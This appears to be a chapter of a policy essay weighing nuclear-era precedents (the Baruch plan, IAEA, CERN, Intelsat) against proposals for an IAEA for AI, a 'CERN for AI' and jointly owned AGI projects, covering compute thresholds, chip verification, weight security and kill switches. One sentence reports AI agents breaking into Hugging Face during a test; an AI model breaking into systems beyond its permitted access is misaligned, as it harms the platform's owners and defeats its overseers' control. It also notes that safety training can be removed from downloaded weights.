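A more flexible negotiator might have got further, but probably would not have saved the plan. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some inspection decisions by majority vote, and Wu cites a historian who thought the Americans should have explored this. But in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his archive. They show that he approved a proposal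 for international inspection in November 1946, though he may only have wanted to look reasonable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

### What came instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest arrangement, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

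IAEA inspectors can audit a country's records, measure its material, and install seals and cameras. Many countries have signed an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites. But inspectors cannot force their way into a building. If a government refuses access or breaks the rules, the IAEA can cut off assistance and report the country to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

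The consultants had warned against much the same system, in which inspectors check dangerous work that stays under national control. Some of their fears came true. Iraq hid a large enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and dozens of others have nuclear industries but have never built a bomb. Military alliances and export controls are part of the reason, but the record is much better than the consultants' phrase "no prospect of security" suggests.

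### Sorting a training run

Applying the 1946 plan to AI would require someone to decide whether a training run was dangerous before it started. Nuclear engineers knew what a plutonium reactor would produce before they built it. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover what an AI system can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. If a company planned to train a model on computer code using 3 × 10^26 calculations, regulators could learn how much compute and what data it meant to use, but they could not be sure whether the finished model would be able to break into a hospital's network.

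Governments have therefore used compute as a stand-in for danger. By 2024, 10^26 calculations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. The company's run would exceed it, but so would an equally large run that produced a harmless model. A smaller run could still produce a dangerous model if the developer used a more efficient method. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and training methods have become considerably more efficient since he wrote.

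Classifying training runs as safe or dangerous in advance works for small, routine runs, which are unlikely to produce anything more dangerous than existing models. For frontier runs, regulators would be guessing. They could treat every frontier run as dangerous, but if they followed the 1946 plan strictly, only an international body could then train frontier models, which would amount to the kind of joint AGI project discussed later.

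Belfield suggests deciding in stages instead. A company would submit a risk assessment before training, outside experts would test the model, and the company might then need regulators' approval to release it. This is more realistic, because the decisions can follow the evidence. However, it loses the clear signal of the 1946 plan, since inspectors would again have to judge whether someone was doing lawful work in an unlawful way. A dangerous model would also exist before anyone had classified it as dangerous, and a thief could copy it during that time.

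Even a model that passed its tests might not stay safe, because a user who has downloaded the weights can remove its safety training. Safety training is a little like denaturing, but undoing it doesn't require building an industrial plant.

### Calls for an IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Such calls have increased in 2026. In September a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where participants also proposed regional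 pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Offering shared computing in return for inspections would closely resemble the IAEA's bargain.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would make that bargain explicit. It would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor whether countries regulated their own frontier developers properly. A separate agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. Belfield would build the agency gradually from the national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

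Such proposals mainly assume that the world lacks enforcement rather than research, and considerable evidence supports this. The UN already has an independent scientific panel on AI. In September, the panel published a brief on how AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel can explain what went wrong, but its explanation does not oblige a company to change anything. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that in the same month President Trump brought together a group of technology executives, who signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation.

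The consultants of 1946 would have objected to separating oversight from frontier research. An agency that did no frontier research would depend on AI companies to tell it what to look for, and the companies have stronger models than anyone outside can use. Starting from institutes that already test models would help, provided the companies also gave them access to unreleased systems.

### The problem of verification

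Belfield thinks AI is in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Large data centres are hard to hide, and many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while every dual-use good on the nuclear export-control list has at least six manufacturers. He describes a scheme in which auditors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether a chip was in use, but nothing about its work.

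Critics doubt that this would be enough. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because it is hard to control how the technology spreads. Chips are easier to count than copies of a model, and monitoring training runs would not catch anyone who had stolen the weights. Developers might also split a run between several smaller data centres. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector who finds them busy learns very little about what they are being used for. Applying the 1946 consultants' approach to AI would mean banning all large data centres outside the authority, but businesses depend on them for ordinary work.

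Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. But governments would have to let inspectors in, and the IAEA is an awkward model for this. It mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civilian sites they choose. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would cover the United States and China, leaving an AI agency with very few frontier models to inspect. Without the exemption, the agency would need the consent of both governments, and either could veto any punishment in the Security Council.

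## CERN and the proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The UN talks on controlling atomic energy ended in failure in November 1949. A month later, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, a French official read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie for a laboratory that several European countries would own together. Twelve countries founded it near Geneva in 1954 as the European Organization for Nuclear Research, or CERN. Its physicists accelerate particles to almost the speed of light, collide them and study what comes out. Despite its name, CERN does not develop reactors or bombs. Its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), runs through a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long.

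People who want a more peaceful model for AI than the Manhattan Project often call for a "CERN for AI". The name suggests shared costs, published results and no weapons. CERN largely fits that description, but the proposals named after it differ widely, and the most detailed one would involve far more secrecy than CERN does.

### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN's open science policy goes further by making all of the laboratory's scientific publications free to read and reuse immediately, and it encourages visiting scientists to publish on similar terms.

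The member states govern CERN through a Council, where each has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing a director-general requires two-thirds of the members, and admitting a new country requires all of them to agree. Countries pay according to their national income. In 2024, Italy paid 9.9% of the members' contributions and Austria 2.2% (Litmaath, 2026, *Welcome to CERN*), but their votes counted the same. A country that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and the Council must publish audited accounts. CERN's Convention lets each member withhold information that it considers important to its security.

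Physicists do not have to work for CERN or come from a member state to use its machines. Most users work for universities, and Americans are one of the largest groups of users, although the United States is only an observer on the Council. A group that wants to run an experiment sends a proposal to a committee of scientists, who judge its merit, and a board chaired by the director-general makes the final decision. CERN does not charge for the particle beams, but the group's universities and national funding agencies pay for most of the detector and help to run it.

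The two biggest experiments at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS, each have several thousand members. They built different detectors to look for the same particles, so each can check the other's discoveries, and in 2012 both found the Higgs boson. Each withholds most of its data for about five years before starting to release it, which gives the people who built the detector the first chance to use the data.

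Before the LHC started in 2008, some people worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked a small group of physicists to assess the risk, and outside scientists reviewed their report. The group's main argument was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without doing any harm, a natural experiment that has no equivalent for AI developers. Most of the group were CERN's own physicists, which was awkward, but any physicist could check their reasoning.

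### The end of cooperation with Russia

CERN worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status, and it later decided not to renew the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, which expired in 2024. The end of the Russian agreement on 30 November affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections.

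These scientists lost access because of where they worked, not because anyone had found fault with their research or shown that it was dangerous. The governments that own CERN set its policy of openness to non-members and can change it. A shared AI laboratory would probably face such decisions much sooner, because governments already treat AI as a matter of national security.

### Why CERN can afford to be open

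BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* warns that the comparison can make people wrongly believe they know how to build an international organisation for AI. CERN's openness depends on at least three conditions. Frontier AI clearly does not meet two of them and only partly meets the third.

CERN has a policy on supporting spin-off companies, but it has almost nothing to sell and does not depend on sales, so it loses very little money by publishing a discovery. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented to help physicists share information. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, credits the web with 2.9% of the world's economic output, although the figure comes from a study of the whole internet. Juijn and colleagues also complain that most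 of the profits from such inventions went to other parts of the world. An AI laboratory that published everything would risk the same outcome, and they want the laboratory they propose to earn money for Europe.

CERN's research also has little military value, partly by design. In an informal history that he describes as close to propaganda and partly inference, Konrad Seifert writes that the United States supported the laboratory, so long as it had no reactors, because it would tie West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work to set up CERN, had turned down a post in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him.

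CERN therefore took on only work that the consultants of 1946 would have called safe. An AI laboratory could try to limit itself in the same way, such as by studying small models or how models work internally, and could then be nearly as open as CERN. But a laboratory that built frontier models could not separate safe work from dangerous work so easily, because those models are dual-use.

CERN owns a machine, the Large Hadron Collider, that nobody else can afford to copy. It can publish the collider's results without helping anyone build another one. AI also needs expensive machines, but companies already own many of them, and the most valuable thing these machines produce, a trained model, is a file that a thief could copy.

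The LHC also has a much longer working life than AI chips. It should run into the 2040s after its current upgrade, whereas the chips last four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. CERN's treaty came into force nearly five years after the Lausanne speech. An AI laboratory that took as long to set up and bought its chips at the start would need to replace them by the end.

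### Four meanings of one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The author of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the catalogue in a reply drafted with the AI model Claude. By that account the label can mean a public counterweight to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to make Europe competitive in computing, or a joint project to build frontier models. Proposals from other sources fall into similar groups:

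- **Shared compute.** *Compute for Good* recommends using the EU's AI Factories, which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, as a pilot for a CERN for AI. The London think tank Chatham House describes a body with its own data centres and laboratories, which could involve researchers from countries that lack computing power. This is the closest match to CERN, because outsiders would come to use an instrument that they could not afford alone.
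- **Safety research.** Ho and colleagues named CERN as a model for their AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models.
- **European competitiveness.** In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations developed its plan in response.
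- **Building frontier models.** The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single international facility that would take over all frontier training runs, with a separate agency to monitor the rest of the world. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketched another joint project, which the next section covers.

These plans need different rules. The first could admit almost any competent scientist. The last would put the world's most powerful models in one building, so it would need guards and probably limits on what each worker could know, like those of the Manhattan Project. A politician who promises a "CERN for AI" has not yet said which plan voters would get. BlueDot Impact found that some proposals do not make clear whether they aim to make AI safer or more capable.

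### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The Centre for Future Generations set out its plan in two reports, the first on size and security and the second on governance and law. The laboratory would aim to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, within a budget of €30–35 billion. The laboratory would spend €13 billion on 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and €11.5 billion on connecting and housing them. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, enough for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the rest.

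The money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and later from licences and renting out spare computing power. The laboratory would cost about €10 billion a year, several times as much as CERN. Juijn and colleagues argue that a smaller laboratory would be a riskier investment, because customers would have little use for inferior models. They also oppose spreading the chips across every member country, since chips have to exchange data very quickly during training. They would allow at most five computing sites and put most of the researchers in one place.

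#### How the research would work

The blueprint borrows from ARPA, the US defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would defend their plans during a three-month trial, then get money and considerable freedom to pursue an ambitious goal for five to seven years. The centre thinks the whole enterprise could be justified even if only one programme in ten succeeded. At least a quarter of the money and computing power would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside AI models, because managers might otherwise favour quick commercial results.

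Some directors would coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe. Others would run in-house teams for work that is sensitive or needs close collaboration. The centre thinks spreading research across countries would also help politically, since countries without the main site could still host some of it.

#### Security

Juijn and colleagues would divide the laboratory into two tiers, using a five-level security scale from the US think tank RAND. Most research would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, which should stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold models with dangerous abilities and some defensive work on cybersecurity, disinformation and intelligence. Its security should stop criminal gangs and most standard operations by leading cyber powers.

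The upper tier would also include a unit that collects reports of AI dangers from companies and researchers and passes them to the right authorities. The unit would stay independent of regulators so that companies have less reason to hide incidents.

On RAND's scale, only level 5 offers a plausible defence against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with a budget of about $1 billion. The plan allows for moving to level 5 as the models improve. But if the laboratory caught up with the leading companies, a foreign intelligence service might well make stealing its models a priority, so level 5 protection would need to be ready before then.

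#### Members and models

Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier models, while partial members would pay less and have access only to the less sensitive work. The founders would come from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, joined by Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Admission could depend on a country's record on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Members could also suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the mission, a power the centre thinks many international bodies lack.

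The laboratory would release its models in one of three ways. It would publish the weights of models that posed little danger. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified companies, which would build products with them. It would run the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them through a service, a form of structured access.

Licensing, the middle option, is the weakest because every licensed company would hold a copy of the model, and one careless licensee could leak it. The centre prefers licensing because it would let the laboratory concentrate on research, but a hosted service would be safer for any model too dangerous to publish.

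#### Governance and legal form

Representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and set strategy, while managers would make daily decisions. The centre chose politicians over scientists for the board because it thinks governments would try to influence the laboratory anyway, and it prefers them to do so openly. Two independent expert boards would advise the politicians, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on building and releasing models. The centre also wants protection for whistleblowers and public disclosure of what the models can do, including models still in training. A separate plan would set out in advance which developments, such as a new dangerous capability, should trigger stricter oversight.

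The centre recommends setting up the "CERN for AI" as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. CERN, by contrast, is a treaty organisation. A Joint Undertaking can take private money, sell products, admit some non-EU countries and pay competitive salaries. It can also be set up quickly. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation would take years.

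Despite its speed, EuroHPC recruited fewer people than it had planned and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. The centre blames unclear lines of authority and restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC imposed on itself.

### Where the blueprint departs from CERN

| | CERN | The blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Military and security work | The Convention forbids military work | Includes cyber defence and possibly intelligence |
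| Results | Published | Open by default, with secret programmes |
| Countries that are not full members | Their scientists can join the main experiments | Access mostly to less sensitive work |
| Income | Mainly member states | EU, states, companies, licences and rented computing power |
| Legal basis | A treaty between states | A body under EU law |

Some of these changes follow from the danger of the technology. A laboratory that found a way to automate cyberattacks could hardly justify publishing it by pointing to CERN's policy of openness. Other changes have more to do with money, since licences are worth more if competitors cannot get the same model for free. The centre also wants to protect new algorithms from industrial espionage as well as from misuse.

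This creates a conflict of interest that CERN mostly avoids. The laboratory's leaders would decide which programmes were sensitive, and could protect their income by doing so. The centre says that hiding information without a clear security reason should be a warning sign that could end a programme. But the board members who enforced this rule would represent governments that had invested billions and hoped for a return. An outside body that could inspect the secret programmes and had no share in the profits would be a better check than an advisory board.

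### What the EU has set up so far

The Commission's pilot is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which helps scientists use AI in their own fields. It is a virtual institute with no central laboratory. On 15 October 2026 it opened the RAISE Hub. According to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026), the hub gives researchers a single place to find data, computing power and expertise.

On the same day, the Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the drug company Sanofi among the first to make pledges. Contributions can include advanced models, computing power, data and training, and contributors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. RAISE is therefore a good example of the sharing approach, although some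 of the tools it shares belong to outside contributors. A company that lends scientists its model still decides how the model works and whether they can keep using it after the pledge ends.

Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that RAISE started with €107 million, and also gives a figure of more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure seems to match the Commission's earlier target for all AI spending in its main research programme, so RAISE would probably get only part of it.

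The Commission's second project is the Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025 to bring together Europe's leading AI companies and researchers. The most concrete step towards a European frontier laboratory came on 2 December 2026, when France announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance what Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls "sovereign" European AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls it the European Future AI Lab and says it will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion. That is about a thirtieth of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary.

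Europe is spending much more on computing power, but the EU has so far been less willing to create a shared research institution. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the start of a competition to build seven very large data centres. In November von der Leyen put their cost at about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. This is close to the cost of the whole blueprint, but it would pay for seven separate sites with no common research mission or shared rules for the models trained there.

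### Would a new laboratory make AI safer?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* considers three versions of the idea. The author thinks that merging the leading companies into one project during a pause in development would make AI safer, but does not expect their chief executives to agree. A new laboratory that tried to catch up would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. A research centre without enforcement powers would not change the companies' incentives. The author would rather see binding limits on dangerous AI first, followed by an agency like the IAEA to verify them.

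The doubts about catching up are reasonable. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they thought this would match the leading companies in 2026. The year is almost over and the laboratory does not exist, so a competitive version would now need more. Even in 2024, Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter, enough to pay for the whole three-year plan in about six months. The Centre for Future Generations itself lists losing the competition for talent and building the infrastructure too late among the main pitfalls in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*.

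A co-author of a "CERN for AI" proposal wrote in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they no longer favour a public effort to compete directly with the frontier labs, but still think Europe should build more computing power. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty.

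Juijn and colleagues answer the critics differently. They agree that Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same method. Their laboratory would fund several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI at once, including systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. The companies mostly copy one another, so a public laboratory could try ideas they consider too risky. It would still train some large models, partly to gain experience, but it could do useful safety research without having the world's best model.

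This answer is stronger than it was in 2024 because open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best public models. Safety researchers can therefore study nearly current systems without training their own. Juijn and colleagues allowed for this possibility, and said that the laboratory should then mostly build on open models. But relying on open models also weakens their case for spending €13 billion on chips. Testing new ideas at full scale would still take a lot of computing power, though perhaps not as much as the largest companies have. The remaining argument for a European frontier model is mainly independence, in case American companies raise their prices or withhold their models.

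The critics also assume that enforcement is a bigger problem than research. A public laboratory could not make a company use a safer method, but regulators can only require methods that exist, and Juijn and colleagues are right that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute's plan includes both a laboratory and an inspectorate, which fits the 1946 consultants' view that inspectors should also do research. A public laboratory could train those inspectors even if its own models were never the best.

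## Proposals for one jointly owned AGI project

A joint AGI project would be a single project to build artificial general intelligence, owned by several states or investors. The owners would share the profits and some of the decisions, and would keep the model weights and training methods secret. Most proposals also include banning rival projects or absorbing them. The project would therefore combine the sharing approach, for money and votes, with the control approach, for the technology.

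The closest precedent is probably Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle the arrival of AGI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. The paper, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat deserves as much attention as CERN and the Manhattan Project. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use AGI mainly for business, as they did with satellites, rather than for war or pure science.

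### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race but led the world in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite system, which would mostly have connected rich countries, but the US government wanted a global one that would help it win over developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other nations. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat.

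Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' shares kept it from ever falling below 50.5%. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans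 had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The US position weakened, as everyone had expected. The other countries had accepted US control partly because the interim agreements promised new negotiations later, when those countries would be in a stronger position. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT by 1979. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

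Forethought draws several lessons from this. A powerful country may choose to share control of an important technology even when it could build it alone. Weighted votes can keep that country in charge while giving its allies some influence. A small group can also agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later. AGI would matter much more to armed forces than satellites did, which makes sharing harder. But the United States depends more on its allies this time, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are currently irreplaceable in making advanced chips.

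The analogy is weakest on timing. The United States could promise to give up votes later because it expected other countries to catch up anyway. A country that reached AGI first might pull further ahead, and would then have little reason to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that growing American dominance could make such a deal less likely.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill, a philosopher, developed the idea into a detailed plan with a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, although he is sure that many of his details are wrong. These are the main terms:

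- Nine countries would found the project. Five are the English-speaking intelligence allies known as the Five Eyes: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their role in making chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.
- The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.
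- Members could train a model with more than 10^27 calculations outside the project only if the project approved. They would also have to accept checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research.
- The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.
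- Countries that stayed outside but obeyed the training limit would be in good standing. They would get cheap, restricted access to the models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.
- The treaty would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

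MacAskill acknowledges that this arrangement is unfair to most of the world's population. He gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would refuse anything less, and because the likely alternative is an AGI that it controls alone. He also accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would have a big enough lead to slow down when the work became most dangerous.

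Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. This is an awkward compromise, since founders are chosen partly for their role in making chips and Taiwan has the most important chipmaker.

In a joint project, the United States would share costs with other countries, recruit their researchers more easily and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close. That is true, but an American president who believed AGI was close would also have more reason to keep it under national control.

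### What the junior members could block

Most questions would need only a simple majority, which the United States could reach alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, publishing its weights and choosing its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Suppose the United States wants to publish a model's weights. Assume that countries hold all the equity, so that every share carries a vote, and that the eight junior founders divide their 15% equally. Each then has 1.875% of the votes. The United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points.

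| Who votes against | Votes in favour | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four junior founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Blocked |
| All eight junior founders | 85% | 1 of 9 | Blocked |
| Every country except the founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes |
| Every country except the founders, plus one junior founder | 65.1% | 8 of 9 | Blocked |

Four countries with 7.5% of the votes could therefore stop the release. This strong protection depends entirely on the rule about founders, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. The treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the release would go ahead in the first two cases. To block it, all eight junior founders would have to win over more than half of the remaining voters.

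Company-owned shares could weaken the junior members further. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project did not count their shares as votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass any major decision alone under the draft treaty. A final treaty would need to include the founder rule and state which shares count towards the total.

Even with the founder rule, the junior members could only block decisions, such as deploying a model. They could not outvote the United States to order more safety research or choose a different project director. The United States could also block any decision, since all the other members together would have at most 48% of the vote.

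### Splitting the weights and the chips

Votes would not help much if the United States seized the data centres after creating AGI. MacAskill would therefore put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have "kill switches" for shutting down the data centres.

The project would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them would take at least six founders acting together. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the decryption key in a random curve. Each founder would hold one point on the curve. Any six points would be enough to recover the curve and the key, while five would leave every possible key equally likely.

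This would protect a stored model much better than one in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and training changes the weights constantly. Once six founders had unlocked the model, whoever controlled the machines might be able to copy it. Some chips can protect data during use, but Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the industry generally considered this impractical for frontier models.

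If any founder could use the kill switches alone, a dispute with one small country, or a spy in its government, could halt the whole project. If six founders had to agree, the switches would be safer but slower to use in an emergency. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject them anyway. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. But the United States would then keep its own half of the computing power if it broke the treaty.

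### MAGIC: a monopoly for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter version, in which only one secure facility in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block large training runs everywhere else. They suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations, which is a thousandth of MacAskill's figure and about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

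Scientists at MAGIC would work in separate compartments, on machines with no internet connection. They would have to accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects. Member countries would share the benefits, probably starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

MacAskill wants bigger training runs to gain a lead, whereas MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build provably safe versions. It would slowly make these more capable if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. This plan is more cautious but relies on the worldwide ban, since a consortium that stopped while others continued would soon fall behind. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

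The MAGIC proposal also acknowledges that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down, and that recruiting from many countries would make secrets harder to keep. To address the second problem, it would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight", but the MAGIC proposal does not set out how members would vote, so it is hard to tell what a country without access to the research could do if it disagreed with the people running the facility.

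The MAGIC paper describes its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". Its co-author Andrea Miotti has since taken a firmer public position, calling in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) for governments to act without waiting for another warning.

### Brundage's gradual merger

Brundage proposes that companies and countries merge their work in stages. They would first design secure chips and data centres together and aim for the highest of the five RAND security levels. Next, they would share safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would do all this before combining their computing power and training methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute it, mostly as weaker models or through services that the project controlled.

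The order matters because thieves could steal any advance the partners made before their security was good enough. It also lets the partners build trust with smaller commitments. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also promise to join on the condition that enough others did, so that none took a large risk alone.

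Brundage summarises the politics as "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". The most important decisions would need approval from a wide range of groups, and randomly chosen people might make some of them. He would limit how many training secrets each employee knew, but warns that if the project as a whole were too secretive, it would get less outside criticism and make rivals more suspicious. He hopes that China and eventually all other countries would take part. MacAskill's plan specifies votes and shares much more precisely, but Brundage better explains how competitors might start to cooperate.

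Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He compares allied, private and purely national projects on seven qualities. In his judgement, the allied project ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. His main precedent, the F-35 fighter jet programme, gave allies different levels of access depending on how much they paid, but became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

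### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

These plans would all need governments to create and fund something new. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes leaving companies in charge and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Any one foreign country might be limited to 20%. Each company's home government would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product.

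There could be one such company or several, and Bostrom does not say which would be better. If there were only one, the government might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to chips, or let it take over those competitors. With several, the system would look much more like today's.

Bostrom's main worry is that a government would seize a company that had become extremely valuable. He would spread its data centres across several countries and have governments promise not to nationalise it. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. As a last resort, the data centres could be designed to keep running only while enough countries sent them signed messages, without giving any one country the power to shut them down.

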